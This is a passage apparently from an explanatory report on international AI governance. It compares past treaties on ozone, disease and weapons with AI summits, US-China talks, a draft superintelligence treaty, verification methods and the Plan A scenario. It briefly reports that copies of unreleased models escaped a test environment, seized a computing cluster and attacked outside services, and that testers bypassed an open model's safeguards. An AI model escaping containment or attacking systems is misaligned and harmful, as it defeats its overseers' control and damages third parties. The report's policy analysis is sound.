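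The researchers discovered the increase by measuring air far from any factory. CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about fifty years, so if emissions keep falling, its concentration should fall at a predictable and gradually increasing rate. Instead the decline slowed. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, so the new gas was coming from the north.

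Scientists needed stations closer to the source to locate it. They used one at Gosan, on a South Korean island, and another on Hateruma, in the far south of Japan. Both record pulses of polluted air when the wind blows from the Asian mainland. The scientists used weather data to trace each pulse's path over the previous days, then calculated which map of emissions would best reproduce all the measurements. They found that at least 40% to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11.

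China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, but it agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with prompting a crackdown on production. Emissions then fell quickly:

| Yearly emissions of CFC-11 | Before the increase | During it | 2019 |
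|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 7,200 tonnes (2008–2012) | About 15,000 tonnes (2014–2017) | 5,000 tonnes |
| World | About 52,000 tonnes (2002–2012) | About 70,000 tonnes (2018) | 52,000 tonnes |

The worldwide figures for 2018 and 2019 come from NOAA (2021), which reported a one-year fall of 18,000 tonnes, or 26%. The earlier average follows from the size of the 2018 discovery. All these figures are uncertain by several thousand tonnes.

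CIRES, a research institute in Colorado where Montzka is a fellow, described the episode as the first known substantive violation of the protocol, and Montzka said the protocol appeared to have passed "a major test". Any delay to the recovery of the ozone layer was probably small. Still, the increase went undetected for about five years, and the stations could not locate the rest of the new emissions because they cover only part of the world. Foam and other products in eastern China may also hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, which will leak out slowly. That is more than two years of global emissions at the 2019 rate.

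The cheats seem to have been companies, and their government had no strategic reason to protect them. Countries could also give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, because chemical companies had developed substitutes at a tolerable price. A government that believed its economic and military future depended on more capable AI would lose far more by giving it up, and there is no substitute to offer.

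### Smallpox and polio

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, meaning that one country's failure is enough to prevent it, but smallpox shows that every country can succeed. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign, the disease was spreading in about 31 countries and infecting at least ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

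Somalia, the weakest link in the campaign against smallpox, was poor and at war with Ethiopia in 1977, but it could still eliminate the disease with outside help because smallpox had traits that made this possible. Almost everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, animals did not carry it, and one dose of a stable vaccine protected people for years. Health workers could find each patient and vaccinate everyone nearby. Both superpowers wanted the campaign to succeed, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

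The Soviet Union was turning smallpox into a weapon while it was donating the vaccine. Eradication made that weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating. After needing every country's help to eradicate smallpox, the world depended on every country that had the virus, or could make it, not to release it. In 2017 Canadian researchers showed that the skill to make it was spreading when they assembled horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they had bought by mail for about $100,000.

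Polio has been harder to eliminate. When the eradication campaign began in 1988, the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year in more than 125 countries, and governments hoped to be rid of it by 2000. The wild virus now spreads continuously in only Afghanistan and Pakistan. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) gives these worldwide totals for cases of wild polio:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
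|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 176 | 140 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 99 | 52 |

Afghanistan had recorded 42 polio cases in 2026 by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan had recorded 11 by the start of December, compared with 31 in 2025 (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). The two countries had at least 53 cases between them, already more than their total for 2025.

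Case counts understate how far polio has spread, because the virus paralyses only about one in 200 people it infects. Fifty-three cases therefore suggest around ten thousand infections, most in people who never knew they were ill. This is one reason the methods that eradicated smallpox do not work as well on polio.

The two countries also reinfect each other. Afghan officials told Xinhua that the increase came from refugees returning from Pakistan. The Taliban have at times forbidden vaccinators to go from house to house, and militants in Pakistan have killed vaccinators and the police who guard them. Some parents and local leaders in Pakistan already suspected vaccinators of being spies, and the CIA made this worse in 2011 by using a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. In 2014 the White House said the CIA would not do this again. Inspectors working under an AI agreement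 will face the same suspicion, and a government that uses them for other spying would give it some basis.

Polio in two countries has done limited damage elsewhere. The virus reached Malawi and Mozambique, where it paralysed nine people in 2021 and 2022. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2025) records that laboratories found it in Germany in October 2025, but nobody there fell ill. A population that is mostly vaccinated can stop the virus from spreading widely, whatever happens in Afghanistan. The main burden on other countries is having to keep vaccinating their children and testing their sewage indefinitely.

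The oral polio vaccine carries its own risk because it contains a weakened live virus, which can regain its strength as it spreads where too few children are vaccinated. South Sudan alone had reported 27 cases caused by such vaccine-derived virus in 2026 by late November, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026), a bulletin from the international eradication campaign. Low vaccination coverage anywhere can therefore start new outbreaks even without the wild virus.

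Richer countries are paying less for the last stage of polio eradication. Mike McGovern, head of the polio programme at the charity Rotary International, told The National (2025) that the campaign had cut its 2026 budget by 30%. Spending in Afghanistan and Pakistan would fall by 18%, and surveillance elsewhere by 34%. Polio was still officially an international health emergency in February 2026. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) describes a WHO report that listed funding gaps among the threats to eradication.

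In Harari's argument, it is easy to confuse a few states' ability to block a global goal with their ability to endanger everyone. Two countries have been enough to prevent the eradication of polio, which requires every country to succeed, but they have not endangered everyone, because cases have fallen by more than 99.9% since 1988 and other countries have an effective vaccine. An engineered virus would be different mainly because no vaccine would exist when it appeared.

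### Which of these advantages AI shares

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone layer | Smallpox and polio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stayed out, cheated or fell short | Three states outside, one that left, several that cheated | About ten outside, one vast secret programme and a few small ones | None outside now; Russia late, illegal producers in China | None for smallpox in the end; two countries for polio |
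| Damage so far | No use in war since 1945, but more states able to start a nuclear war | At least 66 deaths | Probably little delay to recovery | Dozens of wild polio cases in most years |
| How others found out | Inspectors, satellites, spies | Defectors and an accident | Air samples | Patients and sewage tests |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | CFCs from a limited number of factories | None |
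| Response | Sanctions, guarantees, pressure on allies | Accusations, then visits that soon stopped | Trade limits, money, publicity | Money, vaccine, health workers |

The inputs to AI training look more like those of a nuclear programme than a biological one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such an agreement, but these facts about chips are not in dispute. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it needs a lot of power and satellites can photograph it.

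Scarcity offers less protection with AI, however, because the number of chips a developer needs keeps falling, while a bomb takes roughly as much plutonium as it did decades ago. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and that number falls by two thirds a year (the invented rate used earlier for training costs), it will take about 370 chips after three years and about 41 after five, few enough to fit in an ordinary room. An inspector who could find every large data centre would then miss the dangerous project. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict algorithm research as well as chips, but research is far harder to detect.

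Running a finished model is even harder to detect. Downloading its weights leaves no trace in the air for inspectors to sample. Violations are also difficult to undo because models can be copied. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare the uranium it handed over with the records of its enrichment plant. They would have no similar way to confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model. A secret stock of smallpox is a closer comparison, though model weights can also be sent over the internet.

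Other states may also have less time to respond when a member leaves an AI agreement. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon 45 months after announcing its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had been working on a bomb for years before that. Finke notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre took around four months. A state that left an AI agreement would still need to obtain chips and train a model, but the other members might have only months to react, rather than the years the nuclear powers had with North Korea.

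Few states can build frontier AI, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate and police, but the agreement would have to restrain those same states. The two superpowers had strong reason to cooperate on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop other countries from getting weapons that the superpowers themselves kept. Agreements that limited the strongest states' own weapons have been more fragile. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which had capped the great powers' battleships, and the limits lapsed two years later. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, and no coalition of smaller states could have forced either Japan or the United States to stay.

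Penalties on outsiders have a similar weakness. Withholding advanced chips would be a good equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, because a country that cannot buy them will struggle to train a frontier model. This could work well against a small holdout. It would have less force against China, which has already had to build its own chip industry under American controls, or against the United States, which is home to the leading chip designer. An agreement between the two would have to rest on each believing that restraint served its own interests.

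Finke suggests that governments accepted unprecedented international inspections of their nuclear plants because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. AI Impacts similarly argues that the taboo on using nuclear weapons was not inevitable and grew partly from a shared understanding of the danger. In autumn 2026, the American and Chinese governments were both still dismissing calls to slow AI down.

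Scher and colleagues see small and middle-sized states as a later problem. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before the next developer did. The two governments could therefore start without universal membership and use that time to bring others in, roughly as the Montreal Protocol grew from 24 signatories to every country in the world.

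### How much was luck?

The record would be less reassuring if the world avoided nuclear war mainly by chance. Kennedy reportedly put the risk that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in war at one in three or higher. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so, although he could not be sure. The paranoid dictator Harari describes would have left that judgement to an AI.

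Luck also played a part in the other cases. During the Sverdlovsk leak, the wind carried the spores over the southern edge of the city and away from most of its million or more inhabitants. Anthrax also rarely spreads between people, unlike the smallpox that the same programme was developing. Paul Crutzen, who won a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, observed that if industry had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine in its chemicals, the ozone hole would have been far worse before anyone knew how to look for it.

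Eighty-one years without nuclear war rule out only the highest estimates of the risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the world would have had less than a 2% chance of avoiding it for that long. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it is 44%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to study a world in which everyone had died. That bias is small for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, and larger for an AI that killed everyone.

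Luck explains much less of the success with ozone and polio. Scientists and doctors measure those harms every year, and the figures fell when countries acted and rose when they stopped. Most of the best-documented narrow escapes came from great powers that had signed the treaties or helped to write them. Petrov's alarm and the Cuban crisis arose between the two superpowers, and the Sverdlovsk leak happened inside one of them. States outside the NPT have had dangerous moments too. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in 1999 and again in May 2025.

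## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations on AI, one treaty and a few pledges about weapons. Almost all of these are voluntary, so they do not directly restrain anyone, but they give some evidence of which states are willing to cooperate.

### Four summits

In November 2023, Britain invited governments, but not Russia's, to Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned that people might misuse the most capable models or lose control of them, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The signatories promised to study these risks together but agreed to no limits.

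Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and gave as examples a model that helps people make biological weapons or one that evades human oversight. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies separately promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. One of them, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), later published GLM-5.3, the open-weight model whose safeguards testers easily bypassed. Because Z.ai sets its own thresholds, it may not have broken its promise.

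About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. Much of it covered access to AI, jobs and energy use, and little of it dealt with catastrophes. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was too vague on global governance and did too little about national security.

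Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and this time the United States, Britain and China all did. The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its measures are voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The declarations from the later summits had more signatories than those from the first two, but set weaker expectations for anyone building a dangerous model.

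### A treaty and two UN bodies

Only one multilateral agreement on AI is a treaty. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, and it opened for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. Countries that sign do not have to carry out the treaty until they ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to take effect.

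The treaty requires its members to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and members may exempt whatever they do to protect national security. They can also choose how far to apply its principles directly to private companies.

The UN General Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. The panel reviews evidence but cannot regulate, and its mandate excludes military AI. It published its first findings in July 2026. The assembly had approved the panel's 40 members that February by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the panel can only advise, the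 United States was objecting to the UN having any role, not to a particular limit on AI.

### Military AI and nuclear launch

Support for declarations on military AI has fallen since 2023. In February of that year, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a declaration at a second conference, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and the United States and China did not. More than 50 states have endorsed a separate United States declaration from 2023, but China and Russia have not. These declarations contain guidelines for armed forces to test their systems, obey the law of war and keep people responsible, but no ban on any weapon.

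The pledges on nuclear weapons are narrower and bear directly on Harari's paranoid dictator. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make such decisions. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes the agreement as a first for the two countries. It followed months in which China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks.

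These pledges cover four of the nine nuclear powers. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined neither. North Korea probably comes closest to the regime Harari describes, and Russia has the largest arsenal. In late 2025 more than 100 states supported a UN resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

The pledges still let a ruler rely on AI for everything he knows about a suspected attack, and other countries cannot inspect the software in a nuclear command centre. The pledges may also have changed nobody's behaviour, since hardly any ruler wants to give up the power to launch. Von Stein raised this problem about treaties in general.

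### Who is missing

| Agreement | Who joined | United States | China | Binding? | Dangerous uses it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | The same, with a plan for risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | No | Very few |
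| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | No | Very few |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The EU, Britain, Japan and others | Signed | No | If ratified | Threats to rights and democracy, not defence |
| Vote on the UN panel's members, 2026 | 117 countries in favour | Against | In favour | No | None; it assesses civilian risks |
| Military AI, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes | No | Military uses in general |
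| Military AI, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No | No | Military uses in general |
| Military AI, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 countries | No | No | No | Military uses in general |
| Nuclear pledges, 2022 and 2024 | Four of nine nuclear powers | Yes | Yes | No | AI decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The most important gaps are the absences of the United States and China, at least one of which stayed out of six of these ten agreements. If both stay out of an agreement, its signatories together have at most about a tenth of the compute behind the leading AI systems, no matter how many countries sign. Compute is a good measure of who could build a new and more dangerous model, though a poor one of what an army can do with a simple drone.

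Small states are missing from many of these lists too, often because nobody asked them to join. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Their absence shows very little about whether they would cooperate. The signatures of small states that did join are also weak evidence, because a promise to be careful with frontier models requires no change from a country that has none.

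A government that refuses to sign an international agreement on AI may still act on its own. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes how the Trump administration set up a secret licensing system, compulsory in practice, for American frontier models. The administration also used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. The licensing system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so people can still download them.

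Since 2025, China has signed more agreements than the United States, but none of those in the table stops Chinese companies from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for over two years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who points this out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), called it remarkable given how fast AI was developing. The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw them largely as a way to steady relations between the two countries, much like earlier talks on climate. The American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a specialised channel for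 managing risks.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their officials discussed AI again just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. After the visit, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

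The two announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, differ slightly. The White House text describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026". The text from China's State Council schedules it "in November 2026" and uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two texts match in substance, and neither commits anyone to limit what a company may train or publish.

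Nobody has said publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An obvious candidate would be an episode from July 2026, when several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If they had attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might well have suspected the American government. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety China warns that a malfunction could be mistaken for a deliberate attack in this way.

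A warning could prevent that mistake only if the other government took the call and believed what it heard. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel may face the same problem, although the two militaries also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

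On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

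Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a war.

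Xi's words were more general. In Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting, he says, without singling out military decisions, that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

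It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November met as a separate body. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but the only AI result he described afterwards was the military pledge. If officials compared their testing methods, they have not announced a common standard. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The pledge extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, and a second American president has now endorsed human control in talks with Xi. But the two governments have so far agreed only to talk, warn each other and keep humans involved in decisions their generals would not want to hand over to AI anyway. Neither has accepted a limit that would set it back in the race to build more capable AI.

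### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to go further and support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. The letter did not define the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

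The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, examined the three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response.

Some evidence supports the first claim. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and in a simple model by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032. But IFP found no agreement on whether AI was already speeding up its own progress. Anthropic's measurements suggested a faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for instance if developers ran short of useful data.

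IFP considers the dangers plausible but hard to measure. If models improved much faster, defenders would have less time to prepare for each new ability, and people would oversee less of the work. The July escape happened while humans were still doing much of the research.

Most of the objections concern the remedy. IFP calls "pacing" vague and warns that a slowdown could delay economic growth and new medicines. The letter also gives little justification for its claims. In September, Bessent objected to any pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a stronger argument against one country stopping alone than against the letter, which asks for tools that two suspicious governments could use to check on each other. Such tools would be one way to find out whether China would slow down.

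OpenAI and Anthropic may also have a commercial motive, since they are among the leaders and a rule that slowed everyone equally could preserve their position. Their conduct makes this a less convincing explanation of the whole campaign. In September, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also held back some of his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both did this without a promise from their Chinese competitors.

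IFP suggests a compromise in which the government would define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff into safety research or into products based on existing models. Progress might still be much faster than it is today, which answers some of the worry about lost benefits. But people who disagree about the danger would probably also disagree about where to set the threshold.

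### Why governments take these positions

American officials give two reasons for avoiding binding limits. The first is the need to stay ahead of China. Bessent argues that the country's technological lead is its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, and Trump said in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The second is opposition to international control itself. Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation again on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. A trustworthy Chinese promise to slow down would weaken the first reason but not the second.

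China's government says it wants AI under human control, and it supports a role for the UN. But it suspects American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Before the September talks, its state broadcaster published two conditions, which the Center for American Progress quotes. The two sides would have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules applied equally to its own companies. The broadcaster singled out Anthropic, which has lobbied for tighter limits on China's access to chips.

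The Center for American Progress thinks China's rulers may also have a selfish reason to cooperate. An out-of-control AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably worries more about a careless American company than a Chinese one. This is an inference about what Chinese leaders think, and the same worry could just as easily persuade them to build powerful AI faster.

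Countries without frontier models mostly want access to them. At the New Delhi summit, India promoted a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely, and in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Many of these countries also prefer the UN, where each has a vote, to summits where the host chooses the guests. They have little to lose from a limit on training the most powerful models, because they could not train them anyway. They would have more reason to resist a ban on open-weight models or tighter chip controls, because either could leave them dependent on whatever American and Chinese companies agreed to sell them.

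## Proposals for dealing with states outside an agreement

No government has yet accepted an international limit on how capable an AI its companies may build. Several research groups have worked out what such a limit could look like, and each has had to decide what to do about countries that refuse it.

### A ban led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that acts only when both agree. Other countries could join the treaty, and perhaps later the council.

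The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risks. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training another like it, although people could keep using the original.

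Members would have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

Treaty members would normally first refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to a country outside the treaty. Only a few companies could break this embargo, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The country could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor them, but members could stop that too.

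A companion post by MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, adds incentives to join. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade in CFCs. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere. A country that went ahead anyway could face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its chips.

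Even a state with no interest in superintelligence would cause problems by staying outside an agreement. MIRI points out that members would have to pay to monitor it, and that a member might secretly move forbidden research there.

Chip embargoes have leaked before. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute. A joint embargo should leak less, because China would help enforce it and inspectors would track each new chip from the factory. But a holdout might not need many chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 6,600 chips, or one per cent of that central estimate, could pass the draft's upper limit in under two days. A training run a hundred times larger, nearer the scale of recent frontier models, would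 take the same chips about six months, which gives other countries more time to notice.

MIRI also worries that researchers outside the treaty would find better algorithms, so that a rogue project would need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, the largest training run allowed without permission (the lower threshold) would, in a little over four years, produce a model as good as one trained at the upper threshold today. But MIRI expects that a country with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

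The draft would also ban the research. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Members would pay former AI researchers to do safer work. This could slow a holdout that depends on foreign experts, but it wouldn't stop experts who already live in that state. The proposal also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research themselves. If the employees who signed the letter on pacing the frontier are right that companies are close to automating such research, a holdout with a good model would need fewer human experts.

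### What inspectors could establish

To verify compliance with an agreement like this, inspectors would have to confirm what countries declare and look for anything they have left out. In a declared data centre, they would check that the developer trained its models as it claims and that its safety test results are genuine. They could rerun part of a declared computation to see whether the results match. Security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews with staff could provide further evidence. Governments would have more confidence in several independent methods than in any one of them.

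Much of this technology is unfinished. Scher and colleagues expect that chips secure enough to monitor remotely would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to monitor the chips on site, or the chips would have to stay off.

The larger an undeclared data centre is, the easier it is to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Running a model is harder to monitor than training one, so an agreement made after models had learned to do dangerous work would need more intrusive inspections than one made before.

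*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as those in weapons, face severe political obstacles because armed forces don't want foreigners examining their equipment. The autonomous weapons that Harari warned about at Davos may therefore be among the hardest for an agreement to cover.

Most inspection methods need the consent of the country being inspected. A state outside the agreement hasn't given it, so other states would have to rely on satellites, intelligence services and people who leave the country. They might find a large data centre that way, but they would have trouble proving what its chips were being used for.

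### Plan A

Some people who share MIRI's fears think a ban lasting decades would collapse or leave too much time for secret projects. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, both countries declare their chips and move them to data centres that the other can audit. Companies publish how they train their models. The two governments set a shared limit on AI capability and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Over the following years, those AIs help researchers make superintelligence safe.

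Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI compute is in data centres large enough to declare. They estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that such equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. He adds that a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, which is one reason Plan A ends around 2040.

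The secret project in the scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million in 2029. Smugglers may have brought more than 500,000 into China by the end of 2025, so a hidden stock that large is plausible. But open projects would have a couple of hundred times as much compute. The estimate of a decade depends on that ratio and assumes the secret project doesn't find or steal a much better algorithm.

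Alexander describes countries other than the United States and China as observers with hardly any vote, who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Alexander doesn't think their participation is strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI on its own. This may underestimate them, since Europe and other mid-sized economies could probably combine enough computing capacity to build a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up with the frontier would cost far more.

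Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that governments can see each other's data centres and still refuse a deal. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington might reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspectors can report whether a country is complying with an agreement, but they can't give it a reason to keep complying when its leaders or its relative power change.

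Friedman also thinks the scenario takes other countries' cooperation for granted. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply chain, so a coalition would need their help to make an embargo work, and they would demand security guarantees, exemptions or money in return.

Plan A's supporters don't dispute that it is unlikely to happen. According to Friedman, individual authors put the chance at between 3% and 15%. Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, the risk of total catastrophe would still be about 15%. The case for Plan A is that the alternatives are worse, which could be true even if the plan is unlikely to happen. But the low odds matter to a government with limited time and influence, which might achieve more by pursuing a smaller agreement that it could get.

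Friedman recommends starting with advance notice of large projects, limited access to civilian data centres, crisis hotlines and common tests for dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to their treaty that starts with declarations and exchanging information. In autumn 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue. These would fit either plan, but they do not let anyone inspect a data centre.

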